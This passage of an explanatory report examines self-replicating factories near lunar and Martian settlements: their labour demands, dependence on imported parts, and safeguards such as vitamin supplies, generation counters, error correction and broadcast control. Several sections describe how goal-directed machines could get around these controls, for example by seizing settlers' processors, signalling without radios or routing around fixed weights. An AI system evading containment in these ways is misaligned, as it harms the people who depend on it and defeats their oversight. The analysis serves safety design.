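Whatever its exact size, a settlement at the break-even point has no one free to watch a factory, because a guard's hours would have to come out of food, repairs or child care. Larger settlements would have more time to spare. By Salotti's formula, growing from 110 people to 1,000 cuts the time each person spends on the air supply by nearly four-fifths, and on farming by about half.

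In *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling*, Arguello, Hammer and colleagues (2023) arrive at a minimum of only 22 people because they ask an easier question. In their simulation, each settler has a set of skills and one of four personality types, and accidents and quarrels wear people down. The settlers already have a habitat, steady power from a nuclear generator, and three years of air, water and food in storage, and a ship is due from Earth every 78 weeks. A colony counts as stable if it keeps at least ten people for 28 years, or recovers within a year and a half whenever it drops below ten.

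Each starting size got only five runs. Colonies of 22 passed, but colonies of 26 and 38 failed, so chance clearly had a large effect on the results. Every starting size above 50 passed.

A settlement of ten would have few people to spare. Arguello and colleagues set ten as the minimum because air, water, food and waste need constant work, accidents also need handling, and each of these five jobs takes two skills. With one person for each skill, eight people would keep the colony alive and two would deal with emergencies. If those two were busy with a factory that wouldn't stop growing, nobody would be left to handle another emergency, such as a burst pipe.

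Other estimates are far higher. *Mars Colonization*, a review article, cites the astronomer Chris Impey's figure of at least 5,000 people for long-term survival. A settlement that large could spare people to work as full-time inspectors, but it would probably take decades to reach that size.

Inspection would also take more labor as the machines multiplied. At one hour per machine per week, 50 machines would occupy little more than one full-time worker, and 800 would occupy 20. If the machines doubled every 90 days, they would grow from 50 to 800 in about a year. Twenty workers would be almost a fifth of a settlement of 110. Cameras could count the machines, but someone would still have to check their instructions.

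### How long help would take

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to travel between Earth and the Moon, so an engineer in Houston could, with slight difficulty, drive a lunar vehicle and help the settlers disconnect a machine. Mars is between 54.6 and 401 million kilometres away, according to The Space Review, so a signal takes 3 to 22 minutes each way. An engineer on Earth would wait 6 to 45 minutes for the answer to a question. That is fast enough for diagnosing a fault or sending new software, but too slow for directing a struggle over an airlock.

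People and equipment take much longer to arrive. Apollo crews reached the Moon in about three days, and a rescue mission could leave at almost any time if a rocket were ready. Launch windows to Mars are 26 months apart and the journey takes seven to nine months, so settlers who called for help just after a window closed could wait almost three years. Arguello and colleagues assume deliveries every 78 weeks, which is more often than these windows allow.

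A rescue ship then has to land. Elvis and colleagues report that NASA recommends keeping new landers at least 2 kilometres from equipment already on the surface. Machines that had spread over the flat ground around a landing site could make relief flights dangerous just by being there.

Distance is also central to *Dark Skies* (2020), in which the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that humanity should give up ambitious expansion into space for at least several centuries. Milligan's review, *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (2024), lists Deudney's four main fears: weapons in space will make nuclear war more likely, expansion will lead to an authoritarian world state, people will turn asteroids into weapons, and a Mars colony will eventually fight Earth. Deudney treats settlements mainly as a danger to Earth. He says little about AI, as Cody_Fenwick notes in *Summary of and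 thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* (2022), but he does argue that Earth couldn't stop distant colonies from developing unfriendly AI. If Earth is too far away to stop a colony from developing such machines, it is probably too far away to rescue the colony from them.

Milligan thinks Deudney is too sure of where expansion leads. He suggests that the danger from asteroid weapons might peak for a limited period and then fall, since the technology for aiming an asteroid at Earth could also deflect one. Settlements may likewise be most vulnerable in their early years and safer once they have more people and spare capacity. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, argues that new institutions could reduce many of the risks Deudney describes, as well as the risk of tyranny that concerns Cockell. Institutions could decide in advance who may land machines near whom, but they would do much less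 for settlers who were already short of air and eight months from the nearest ship.

### What the settlers have on their side

In most versions of the scenario, the settlers arrive first, so they can occupy the best ridge before any seed lands. The ring of panels and cables that could shut them out would protect their own site just as well, at least until someone sent a rover with legs, which Elvis and colleagues expect would step over the cables.

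The settlers may also control the power plant, the spare parts and the landing site. If a new factory drew its first electricity from the settlement, they could stop it by cutting the power. They would have to act early, because they would lose this advantage as the factory built its own solar panels. Control of the landing site would remain useful for longer if the machines still needed parts from Earth.

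The surroundings are hard on machines too. At a typical site near the Moon's equator, the temperature changes by about 300 °C between day and night, and the floors of the cold traps stay below −180 °C. Radiation gradually damages computer chips. On Mars, dust settles on solar panels and cuts their output. Every landing on the Moon also sprays grit, which can jam moving parts. The Apollo 12 lander's exhaust removed several tons of soil, and Elvis and colleagues expect the spray to get worse as landers grow heavier. Much of this would also damage the settlers' equipment, but they could bring a broken pump indoors and examine it themselves.

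Settlers with nuclear power could use the two-week lunar night to disable a solar-powered factory. Unless the factory had large batteries, they could cut its cables and remove parts without opposition. Near the poles, the settlers would have to wait for a shorter period of shadow.

Finally, the settlement may have machines that it still controls, which could do the counting and inspecting that a community of 110 has no time for. They could also disable the other machines. If twenty of them each disabled one machine a day, they could clear a population of 50 in about three days. But a population that doubled every 90 days would grow by more than twenty machines a day once it passed about 2,600, and the defenders would fall behind. Letting the defenders copy themselves would solve that problem, but the settlers would then have two growing populations to control. If both ran the same software,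 a single fault could affect them all.

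## The case that the machines would still depend on Earth

Machines would need spare parts whether they threatened the settlers or defended them. The strongest argument from engineers who doubt the scenario is that a machine would need a whole industrial civilisation to build a copy of itself. A digger needs a computer and motors, and the motors need bearings and insulated wire. On Earth, each of these comes from a factory that buys its tools and chemicals from other factories. If the machines could not make even one of the necessary parts, tools or chemicals, they could copy themselves only until their stock of it ran out.

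### What a factory would have to make

Freitas and Merkle distinguish between a factory's closure of matter, energy and information. A factory has closure of matter if it can make everything it consists of from local material. One way to check this is to see whether the factory could have made every piece in it, down to the last screw, which is called parts closure. *Are self replicating machines feasible* also includes all the tools needed to make the pieces, and treats closure of nearly 100 per cent as the most critical issue for self-replication.

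Henry Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit shows how hard it would be for a factory to replicate itself. Freitas and Merkle describe how ore, limestone and coal went in at one end of a 1,100-acre site with 100 miles of railway, and finished cars came out at the other. The Rouge made nearly every part of a car, but to replicate itself it would also have had to make everything in the complex, including the blast furnaces and locomotives.

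Energy and information look easier. A factory can run on sunlight, but if it can't make solar cells it must import its power supply. Freitas and Zachary put the full description of NASA's 100-ton seed at 272 billion bits, or about 34 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. A factory that can follow the description may still be unable to cope with a burst pipe, so it might need direction from Earth. Freitas and Merkle count that need as incomplete closure of information.

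Filling one gap can open others. A factory that can't make valves needs a valve-making machine, which has parts of its own. Suppose that for each part already on the list, the factory must add λ new parts on average. Freitas and Zachary point out that the list stays finite only if λ is less than 1. An initial list of P parts then grows to

P + λP + λ²P + ... = P / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.5 the list doubles, and with λ = 0.99 it becomes a hundred times as long. The formula is the standard sum of a geometric series. Freitas and Zachary give no value of λ for a lunar factory, and they say that nobody knows the smallest set of machines that could sustain itself.

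A set of machines that can make more of itself already exists on a large scale, because the factories of the United States, taken together, make more factories. Some engineers doubt that anyone could make such a set small enough for a rocket to carry.

### From lunar soil to a ball bearing

The difficulty is easier to see by following a single part, such as a steel ball bearing for a digger's wheel.

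The first and simplest step is to use a magnet to pick out loose metallic iron, which makes up about half a per cent of lunar soil. According to *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to NASA's 1980 study, this iron is fairly pure but is only about a twentieth of the iron in the soil. To get the rest, the study's factory dissolves the soil in hydrofluoric acid and separates the metals in a plant with 34 units and 111 pipe connections, each with at least one valve. Making the acid requires fluorine, and the soil contains only about 100 grams of it per ton. The acid also attacks ordinary pipes and tanks, so before the factory could make steel, it would need some already, either special carbon steel or steel lined with wax or plastic.

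The iron then needs carbon, which is scarce on the Moon. Freitas and Zachary measure such shortages by an extraction ratio, the mass of soil a factory must process for each unit of product:

R = O / (E × I)

O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the process recovers, which they set at 0.93. As an illustration, this report applies their formula to a common bearing steel that is roughly 97.5 per cent iron, 1.5 per cent chromium and 1 per cent carbon. Using the appendix's figures for lunar soil, a ton of this steel takes 10.5 tons of soil for the iron, 8 tons for the chromium and 108 tons for the carbon. If the factory extracts all three from the same soil, 10.5 tons will supply 99 per cent of the steel, but the remaining 9 kilograms, all carbon, will take almost 100 tons more. It would be cheaper to fly in the carbon.

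Freitas and Zachary found the same pattern for whole factories. For every list of materials they tried, reaching 90 per cent closure took between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 elements, 1,631 for a list of 28 elements, and 2,984 for the 84 elements that American industry uses. They concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 or 95 per cent and import the rest.

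Making the steel also requires a furnace. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, calls furnace linings the forgotten enabling technology of civilisation. The lining has to withstand molten metal, and making one takes a furnace that already has a lining. A seed could bring its first lining from Earth, but it would have to start making replacements before that one wore out.

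The next step is finishing. The balls of a good bearing are round to within about a thousandth of a millimetre, and the factory needs gauges at least that accurate to check them. Freitas and Zachary list ball bearings and precision instruments among the parts that Earth might have to supply. The finished bearing also needs a lubricant that will not evaporate in a vacuum. Silicone oil is one candidate, but it contains carbon, and making it requires chlorine. A ton of lunar soil holds about 20 grams of chlorine.

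The factory can recover and reuse most of these chemicals, but some always escape. Hydrogen is in the tightest supply. NASA's group expected to extract 200 kilograms from a year's soil and had a use for all of it, with 5 per cent allowed for losses. That allowance is the hydrogen in 90 kilograms of water, and one bad leak could use it up. The appendix suggests importing a little hydrogen if necessary. A factory beside polar ice would have plenty, which gives its designers another reason to choose the same ice that the settlers use for drinking water.

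The group nevertheless argues in the appendix that 18 elements, 12 minerals and 11 further chemicals would bring closure of materials to virtually 100 per cent. It admits that a rigorous proof would require adding up every element in every machine, which it did not do. Even with the right elements in the right amounts, making a part such as a bearing would take much more work.

### Why chips are the hardest part

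Silicon is about a fifth of lunar soil by mass, so a chip factory would have plenty of its main ingredient. It would have to purify the silicon until impurities made up as little as one part in a billion, add traces of boron and phosphorus, and etch circuits with a series of acids and gases. The appendix lists the chemicals, based on a 1977 article about how microelectronic circuits were made. The group had not investigated the purification thoroughly, according to the appendix.

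The main objection to self-sufficiency is the weight of the equipment needed to make computer chips. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman's remark that making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment, which puts chips at the top of everyone's list of imports. Marinko adds that a modern chip plant relies on tens of thousands of specialised inputs. He thinks this may be "the entire problem" for a 100-ton seed.

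Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, proposes replacing chips with vacuum tubes, the glass or ceramic valves that early computers used, because tubes can be made from only a handful of materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass, and under much less demanding conditions than chips. Tubes are bulky, so he would wire them as analogue neural networks, which he expects to need less hardware than a conventional digital computer.

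Using vacuum tubes instead of chips would probably make the machines independent of Earth but less intelligent. A processor that runs today's AI has tens of billions of transistors. Ten billion tubes weighing one gram each would come to 10,000 tons, a hundred times the mass of NASA's seed. Analogue circuits would need fewer tubes, but they seem unlikely to close a gap that large. Machines that made all their own parts might be able to dig, smelt and copy themselves, but they could hardly outwit the settlers. Machines that could would need processors from Earth, at least until someone found a way to make chips with much lighter equipment.

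### What the imports would weigh

The case for dependence can also be made with arithmetic. The calculations here use assumed values and do not come from any published study.

A 100-ton factory that could make 96 per cent of its own mass would need 4 tons of imported parts for each copy. Ten doublings would turn one factory into 1,024, and the 1,023 copies would need about 4,100 tons of imports. If Earth sent a fixed 100 tons a year, there would be enough parts for only 25 new factories a year, however many were already working, so growth would be linear instead of exponential.

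| Closure | Imports per copy | Imports for ten doublings | New factories a year from 100 tons of imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 tons | 30,690 tons | 3 |
| 90% | 10 tons | 10,230 tons | 10 |
| 96% | 4 tons | 4,092 tons | 25 |
| 99% | 1 ton | 1,023 tons | 100 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tons | 102 tons | 1,000 |

With a doubling time of one year and 96 per cent closure, the number of factories would double every year for five years, reaching 32. After that, the supply of imported parts would limit growth to 25 new factories a year, giving 157 after ten years instead of 1,024. Saving the unused parts from the early years could raise that total to 251.

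Imported parts also wear out. If they last ten years on average, each factory needs 0.4 tons of replacements a year. At 250 factories, replacements would use up the whole 100 tons and growth would stop.

This is a real limit, but it might take effect too late to protect the settlers. Six of NASA's seed factories would draw as much power as a settlement of 1,000 people, on the earlier assumption of 10 kilowatts per person. Growing from one factory to six would require 20 tons of imports, or 4 tons for each of the five copies. All of that could arrive with the first factory if the initial landing carried 120 tons instead of 100. Filling a square kilometre with 88 factories would take about 330 more tons, delivered over several years, and people on Earth could cancel those deliveries.

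### Where the figure of 96 per cent comes from

All of this depends heavily on the closure figure, and the evidence for 96 per cent is weaker than its frequent use suggests. Marinko attributes a range of 90 to 96 per cent to NASA's 1980 study. Freitas and Merkle trace it instead to earlier studies of non-replicating space factories.

One of those studies contained a design for a plant in space that would build satellites. According to L5 News' *Off Planet Industry*, the plant would take in 150,000 tons of material to produce 100,000 tons of output, and 143,000 tons of the input, or 95 per cent, would come from the Moon. The other 7,000 tons consisted of things that nobody had found on the Moon or that were too difficult to make in space. But the 95 per cent covers only the material for the satellites, including waste, and is little guide to how much of its own machinery the plant could have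 made. A solar power satellite is largely sheet metal, glass and solar cells, and is much easier to make than a machine shop.

Designs that extract only the half-dozen most common elements do worse. The NASA appendix estimates that they would reach at most 60 to 90 per cent.

The estimate for a small machine that uses existing or near-term technology is lower than most of these. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a spacecraft of about 70 kilograms that would copy itself from asteroid material. A robotic arm would scoop up metal powder, the probe would mix it with a binder to make a printable clay, and a 5-kilogram printer would shape the clay into parts for the arm to assemble. The probe would make 47 kilograms of each copy this way, including the frames, brackets, antennas and other mechanical parts. The other 23 kilograms, made up of computers, sensors,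 radios, solar cells and even the power cables, would come from Earth, and copying would stop when the supply ran out. Borgue and Hein round the share made from asteroid material, 67 per cent, to 70 per cent closure.

They also estimated how many copies it would take for such a probe to be cheaper to launch than a fleet of ordinary 25-kilogram ones. Their answer was about 17 at 70 per cent closure, 7 at 75 per cent and 4 at 90 per cent. The first figure looks doubtful. A simple comparison of launched mass reproduces their results for 75 and 90 per cent, but it gives 12 copies at exactly 70 per cent and about 23 for the masses in their own design. Either way, a few percentage points of closure make a large difference to whether the probe would be worth building. They left out development costs, which would probably count against the self-replicating version.

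### What the hardware can do

Ellery's laboratory in Canada has tried to build some of the missing pieces. By 2022 his group had printed most of a working electric motor, but the coils were ordinary wound wire and people still did some of the assembly. The group had also melted aluminium with focused light and laid it directly on silicone plastic, a step towards printing wire and insulation together. An earlier printed motor, with printed gears, drove a simple self-assembling structure of two hinged panels. The group had not printed the vacuum tubes for the computer. Ellery calls self-replicating probes "imminent", but his motor shows only that a printer can make one difficult component. A self-replicating factory would need to make thousands of such components from rock without human help.

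Ellery has an answer to part of Marinko's critique. Marinko points out that nearly all electrical insulation on Earth is plastic, which is made from oil and so ultimately from living things, while glass and ceramic substitutes are brittle and hard to apply to fine wire. Ellery's list of materials includes glass, ceramics and silicone in place of plastic. Readers who replied to Marinko's article made similar suggestions, and several noted that some asteroids contain plenty of carbon compounds, which a factory could turn into plastics by ordinary chemistry. This would help a probe in the asteroid belt more than a factory on the Moon, where carbon is scarce. A factory on Mars could get carbon from the air.

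The replies were less confident about furnaces and chips. One reader recalled a chemist friend who had worked on furnace linings for space and thought the problem would take a decade or two. The same reader called chip-making by far the biggest obstacle. Marinko had asked for a flowsheet, a step-by-step list of the materials entering and leaving each process, for even one simple metal part made without supplies from Earth. Nobody posted one, though one reader said he saw no difficulty in drawing it up. The NASA appendix does contain a flowsheet for extracting metals with acid, so there has been slightly more work on this than Marinko suggests, but it stops well short of a finished part.

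His critique also concerns interstellar probes, so some of it does not apply to a settlement. A seed sent to the Moon would not age for ten thousand years on the way, and it would have some gravity to help separate minerals, which an asteroid lacks. His points about furnaces and chips still apply in full.

Statements from industry go well beyond what this hardware can do. In February 2026 Elon Musk claimed that Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing, will be the first von Neumann machine, and a plan for factories on the Moon followed in August. This prediction and this plan are not evidence of how much of a robot other robots can make, or from what materials.

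Robots that build robots are an old idea. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 Fujitsu Fanuc announced a plant in which industrial robots would make other robots with hardly any human intervention, apart from 100 supervisory staff. That plant could draw on all of Japanese industry for supplies. An Optimus that assembled another Optimus from delivered motors, batteries and chips would be doing much the same job. It would be closer to von Neumann's robot in its sea of spare parts than to a machine that makes its own parts from local raw material. To support Musk's claim, Tesla would need to publish a list of parts showing which ones the robots had made from raw material.

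### How the dependence could weaken

The engineers are doubtful partly because so much design work remains, and capable AI could shorten that work. To close the gaps in a factory, designers have to match every part to a machine that can make it, add machines where none exists, and then check what the new machines need. This takes a long time, but software can do much of it and can also look for designs that avoid scarce elements. In 2020 Borgue and Hein named the immaturity of AI as the most prominent constraint on their probe, because no system of the time could run a large factory unattended. AI has advanced a lot since then. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) also identifies robotics and 3D printing as the areas where most of the progress is needed, and argues that the launch cost of starting a self-sustaining lunar industry could be quite low.

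Some of the work will not go faster with a cleverer designer. A furnace lining may take minutes to design, but the only sure way to learn whether it survives a thousand hours of molten iron is to run the furnace for a thousand hours. A cleverer designer also can't make an existing chip plant lighter, but might find a new process that needs less equipment.

The other reply is that nobody needs to make chips on the Moon if enough can be brought there. In 1990 Gerard O'Neill, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, argued that full self-replication was not worth the cost. Complex parts are mostly light and cheap to launch, he said, so a factory should copy only its heavy, repetitive parts. Borgue and Hein likewise note that chips and other parts that are hard to copy tend to be light.

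If each factory needed 100 kilograms of chips and could make everything else, the chips for 1,023 copies would weigh about 102 tons, roughly as much as the first seed. A sender could land them all at once and bury them under soil to protect them from radiation. Cancelling deliveries would then have no effect until the factories had doubled ten times. This generously assumes that chips are the only import, whereas Borgue and Hein's probe also needs solar cells and cables. But better printing might let the machines make those too, and each import removed makes a stockpile more practical.

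Dependence on imports could also make the machines more dangerous to a nearby settlement. When a factory on the Moon runs out of processors, the nearest supply is in the settlement's rovers, computers and air plant controls. A simple copier would stop until a delivery arrived, but a goal-directed machine might take the processors from the settlement.

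## Building limits into the machines

To keep control of a self-replicating factory, designers could make sure it always needs something from outside, such as imported parts, though engineers usually treat that dependence as a weakness and try to remove it. They could also limit how often the factory copies itself, what it can learn, or which of its machines take part in copying. People can choose these limits freely because they decide what a machine can do before they launch it. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, points out that evolution made living cells multiply by default, and that machines don't have to be built that way.

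### Materials that people can withhold

In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben propose six safeguards for the lunar factory that Ellery's laboratory hopes to build. They model the scheme on a naval fleet's layered air defences, so that a fault that gets past one safeguard meets another. Two of the six are kill switches that cut off the supply of a material.

The first material is ordinary salt. Sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon, so the factory would import salt from Earth and use it to make the acids and other chemicals that turn rock into useful materials. Without salt, the machines could not make silicone plastics, clear glass or one type of motor magnet, or keep their metal-extraction equipment running. People on Earth would control the factory's production by deciding whether to send more salt.

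The second switch is the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which the factory would get from the remains of metallic asteroids that hit the Moon. A central supply at the lunar south pole would serve all the machines, and whoever ran it could stop deliveries. The machines could then no longer make tool steel, another type of motor magnet, light sensors or the cathodes in their vacuum tubes. If the settlers ran the supply, they could cut it off without waiting for Earth.

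Either switch would stop new copies first, while existing machines kept working until their parts wore out. A settlement that relied on the machines for oxygen could therefore halt their growth without losing its air at once. However, every factory would depend on a central supply, and Ellery and Eiben warn that the supply hubs become bottlenecks as the machines multiply.

Neither switch works while a stockpile lasts, and the salt switch may be weaker than it looks. Ellery and Eiben give no figure for the salt each copy needs, and their process recycles some of it. A factory the size of NASA's seed would dig up about 4,500 tons of soil a year. At 20 grams per ton, that soil contains 90 kilograms of chlorine, enough for roughly 150 kilograms of salt, so a factory that could extract the chlorine might not need salt from Earth. The settlement's food stores would also contain the salt that Earth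 was withholding. If each person ate 5 grams a day, a settlement of 1,000 would use about 1.8 tons a year. Both calculations are illustrations and do not come from a published study.

Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that the salt switch would not work on Mars. A material that doesn't occur in nature would be harder to replace. Freitas and Merkle call designs that rely on outside parts "vitamin architecture", and the safety guidelines they helped write recommend vitamins that no natural environment contains. Computer chips might serve the purpose, since a lunar factory probably couldn't make them.

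### Counters that stop the copying

A generation limit works even if nobody is there to withhold anything. In the version Freitas and Gilbreath describe, a factory's instructions contain a fixed number of generation commands. The factory crosses one off at each generation and stops copying itself when none are left.

Suppose the first seed has a counter set to ten. Each time a factory copies itself, it takes one off its own counter and gives the copy the same reduced number. After one round there are two factories set to nine, and after two rounds there are four set to eight. After ten rounds all the counters are at zero and the number of factories is

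N = 2^10 = 1,024

The limit holds only if the parent's counter goes down as well. If the counter went down only in the copies, the seed could keep copying itself indefinitely. After twenty rounds there would be 616,666 factories instead of 1,024, although none would be more than ten generations from the seed.

Ten doublings would also be far too many near a settlement. By the earlier estimate, six NASA seed factories would use as much power as 1,000 settlers. To keep the machines below that number, a counter would have to stop them after two doublings, at four factories.

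Ellery models his counter on human cells. Each chromosome ends in a telomere, a stretch of repeated DNA that protects it. The telomere loses 50 to 200 DNA letters each time the cell divides, and after roughly 50 divisions the cell stops dividing. Ellery's machine would store its instructions in magnetic core memory, a technology of the 1950s to 1970s that holds each bit in a small magnetic ring. The memory would have a tail of blank rings. Before building a copy, the machine would remove one ring from its own tail, then give the copy a tail of the same shortened length.

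He thinks removing a ring is more robust than changing a number in software. But the machine still has to build the copy's tail, and a construction fault could make the tail too long. If each machine makes one copy per generation, one extra ring would double the number of machines descended from that copy.

The main weakness Ellery finds comes from trying to speed up growth. Making two copies per generation instead of one cuts the time to reach 1.5 million machines from 20 or 21 generations to 13, but each machine then needs a second counter to make sure it stops at two. If this counter fails, the machine can keep copying itself without limit. Ellery compares the fault to cancer. Between 85 and 90 per cent of human tumours have switched on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, and their cells can keep dividing. The design with one copy per generation does not need the second counter,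 so it is safer but grows more slowly.

As a last safeguard, Ellery would store a computer virus in each machine's memory. If the machine began a third copy in one generation, the virus would rewrite the settings of its neural networks, the circuits that control its behaviour, so that each network produced only a list of its own settings. He prefers this to his first idea, setting every connection to zero, because thin metal whiskers can grow across gaps in circuits and might restore the connections. The virus would need its own count of copies, because it might never start if it relied on the counter that had just failed.

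Core memory may also be too bulky. Ellery gives a density of 2.5 million bits per cubic metre for its most compact form, in which the program is woven into the wiring. At that density, the 272 billion bits that describe NASA's seed would fill about 109,000 cubic metres. Even memory ten times as dense would fill more than 10,000. Imported chips could offer a simpler counter, because many already contain tiny fuses that a device can blow but not restore. A factory unable to make chips couldn't make new fuses either.

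Owners might be tempted to weaken any of these counters. Once the machines reach their limit, nothing replaces those that wear out, and if a tenth failed each year, half would be gone in under seven years. The owners could land another seed, but it would be cheaper to include a way of resetting the counter. This reset would do what telomerase does in cells, and a fault or an intruder could trigger it.

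### Keeping the instructions intact

Designers can protect a counter, and every other instruction, from copying errors by storing extra information that lets a machine find and repair mistakes.

The simplest method is to keep three copies of every item and go by the majority. If one copy is wrong, the other two outvote it. The vote gives the wrong answer only if at least two copies are wrong. If each copy has a chance p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong result is at most

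3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two copies can be wrong, and the second covers all three being wrong. If p is 1 in 1,000, the result is about 3 in a million, so a description of a million items would contain about three mistakes instead of 1,000. Repairing all three copies at each generation would remove most errors before they could build up.

Ellery and Eiben suggest five copies, like the five computers on the Space Shuttle. The vote then fails only if three copies are wrong, which by the same reasoning happens about once in 100 million. Both methods take a lot of memory, and more efficient codes exist. A Hamming code stores four bits of data with three check bits. Each check covers a different combination of the data bits, so the pattern of failed checks shows which bit is wrong. The code needs seven bits where three full copies would need twelve,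 but it fails if two of the seven are wrong. Reed-Solomon codes are better at correcting bursts of errors. The version that spacecraft use can repair up to 16 damaged symbols in a block of 255.

These codes are the most mature of the safeguards, but they depend on errors being independent. If a tenth of the errors affected all three copies at once, perhaps because the same faulty head had read them, the chance of a wrong result would be about 1 in 10,000, more than thirty times higher than the simple formula gives. Codes also preserve mistakes in the original instructions. If a designer set the counter to 100 instead of 10, every copy would inherit the mistake.

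Another method is to make the remaining errors fatal. The guidelines that Freitas and Merkle reproduce call for encrypting a machine's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it, producing a copy that doesn't work instead of one that works differently. A single missed error can then waste a whole factory, so designers would want to correct errors before decrypting the blueprint. Ellery and Eiben also consider designs in which every mutation causes a breakdown, and cite experiments in which some self-copying computer programs could not evolve.

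Error correction slows the machines' evolution but may not stop it. A generation limit helps by ending the line of machines before many errors accumulate, but the limit itself depends on error correction to stay intact. If either fails, the other becomes less reliable.

### Machines that cannot learn or talk to each other

A neural network's weights are the strengths of its connections, which determine how it responds to sensor readings. Ellery and Eiben would train the weights before the machines were built and then fix them in the circuits. A machine could not learn new behaviour on the Moon, so people could test its responses in advance. Their group has shown a circuit of two artificial neurons steering a small desktop robot around obstacles.

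Fixed weights make the machines less adaptable. A factory with an unforeseen fault would have to wait for people to design a new circuit. Printed components also vary slightly, so each circuit needs fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means changing the weights, which the safeguard is supposed to prevent. Ellery and Eiben call this a quandary and leave it unsolved.

Fixing a machine's weights as a safeguard makes most sense for small circuits whose every response people can check. Large AI models generally run with fixed weights but can still change their approach during a task by using the results of earlier steps. Fixing the weights of a goal-directed machine would therefore not stop it from finding a new way around an obstacle.

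Ellery and Eiben would also give the machines radios that receive but do not transmit, to stop them from pooling their computing power, since many simple controllers working together might do what none could do alone. But the machines then couldn't warn one another of hazards or report their own faults, and the settlers would have to visit each one to find out what it had been doing. Even without transmitters, machines with lamps and cameras could flash messages to each other, and any machine with an arm could leave marks for the next one to read.

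### Instructions broadcast from outside

A machine that has no description of itself can't pass one on. The engineers Eric Drexler and Ralph Merkle proposed a "broadcast architecture" based on this idea, mainly for molecular machines. As Freitas and Merkle explain it, a central computer holds the plans and sends instructions to many simple builders, which carry out each step as it arrives. Living cells work in a similar way. The nucleus sends out copies of genetic instructions, which up to ten million ribosomes follow to build proteins.

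Builders that receive their instructions from a transmitter are simpler because they need no memory for the plans, and people can switch them to a new product by sending different instructions. They are also safer, since they do nothing useful once the transmitter shuts down. NASA's group had considered a similar design for its lunar factory, in which people on Earth would direct the work and the computer on the Moon would only relay their instructions.

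Sending the 272 billion bits of plans over the year that NASA's seed takes to copy itself would require only about 8,600 bits a second, slower than a dial-up modem. One broadcast could serve any number of factories, provided they all did the same thing at the same time. That might be possible inside a workshop, but outside, one digger may hit a boulder while its neighbour doesn't. A lunar factory would probably have to use autonomous diggers and limit broadcasts to building the parts that a new factory can't do without. On Mars, signals from Earth take too long for close control, so the transmitter would have to be in the settlement, which would at least let the settlers switch it off themselves.

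A builder with enough memory could defeat the scheme by recording the broadcast instructions and replaying them, so designers would have to keep the builders' memory very small. An intruder might also send false instructions. Partly for this reason, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) recommends encrypting the broadcast instructions. If a goal-directed machine ran the central computer, the broadcast would extend that machine's control over the builders rather than limit it.

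Freitas and Merkle report a small demonstration of copying under outside control, in which the engineer Suthakorn built remotely operated LEGO robots that could replicate from ready-made parts with the help of surrounding fixtures.

### Splitting up the ability to copy

Tiny machines could copy themselves out of control only if a single small device combined five capabilities, including the ability to move around, according to a Center for Responsible Nanotechnology analysis that Freitas and Merkle quote. Designers could avoid the danger by putting these capabilities in separate machines. The same idea applies to truck-sized machines.

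Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, describes such a division for exploring the stars. In his system, part A is a group of robots that explore and gather material, part B is a slow assembler that turns the material into components for a factory, and part C is the factory, which builds more of A and B. A full probe carries A and B and can start a new colony, while a reduced probe carries only A, so it cannot reproduce and explores until its fuel runs out.

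Barlow also divides the colonies into branch nodes, which send out further probes, and end nodes, which build a factory and explore their own star system but send out none. In the later stages, each branch node would send out about ten full probes and send reduced probes to all the other stars in its area. He estimates that this would cut the number of full copies by a factor of about 1,000.

An end node is less secure than a reduced probe because it still has a factory. Only its instructions stop it from building more probes, and a copying error or a deliberate change could remove those instructions. A reduced probe has no assembler, so changing its instructions would not be enough to make it reproduce.

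A settlement could use the same division by allowing only the first seed to copy itself. If the seed built one factory a year, there would be 11 after ten years instead of 1,024, and the settlers would have only one machine to watch. Ellery and Eiben consider a stricter version, in which a central plant builds all the machines, and reject it as impractical because it gives up most of the advantage of self-replication. Their objection is a good one if the aim is to industrialise the Moon, but a settlement that wanted machinery only for itself might do well without exponential growth. Eleven factories of NASA's size would produce 1,100 tons a year, more than a ton for each of 1,000 settlers.

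Even if machines are built without the ability to copy themselves, people may add it later. Freitas and Gilbreath discuss selling "mule" factories, which can make products but lack some program or process they need to reproduce. They expect a black market in "bootstrap kits" to follow, and doubt that any government or company could hold back the technology for long. A general-purpose factory might also make the missing equipment itself if given the right plans.

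### The Foresight guidelines

The Foresight Institute, an American organisation that promotes nanotechnology, began collecting such safeguards at a workshop in 1999. Many people then feared "grey goo", a swarm of microscopic machines that would consume everything on Earth as they multiplied. Freitas and Merkle helped to draft the resulting guidelines and set them out in their chapter on public safety.

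According to Freitas and Merkle, the guidelines discourage evolution in replicating systems and call for error-free copying, a way to trace every replicator, and a record of what each system has done. Designers should make the machines depend on an artificial fuel or vitamin, or on broadcast instructions, and may program in a date when they stop working. Another suggestion is to route control signals through the whole device so that no part works once removed.

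The first development principle is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A factory designed to copy itself from raw lunar soil, like NASA's, breaks that rule. Its owners could come closer to complying by making it depend on a vitamin (an imported part or material it cannot make itself), but they would have to give up the goal of full closure.

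Freitas and Merkle call a replicator "inherently safe" if it cannot survive mutation or evolve, and does not compete with living things for resources. They want national and international law to prohibit all other kinds. A factory that took the settlers' ice would be competing with them, so it would not qualify even if it never made a copying error. Freitas and Merkle are optimistic that people can manage replicators, because humanity has lived with crops, livestock and microbes for thousands of years and has used engineered bacteria to make insulin since 1982. But that experience comes from Earth, where people don't need machines to supply their air.

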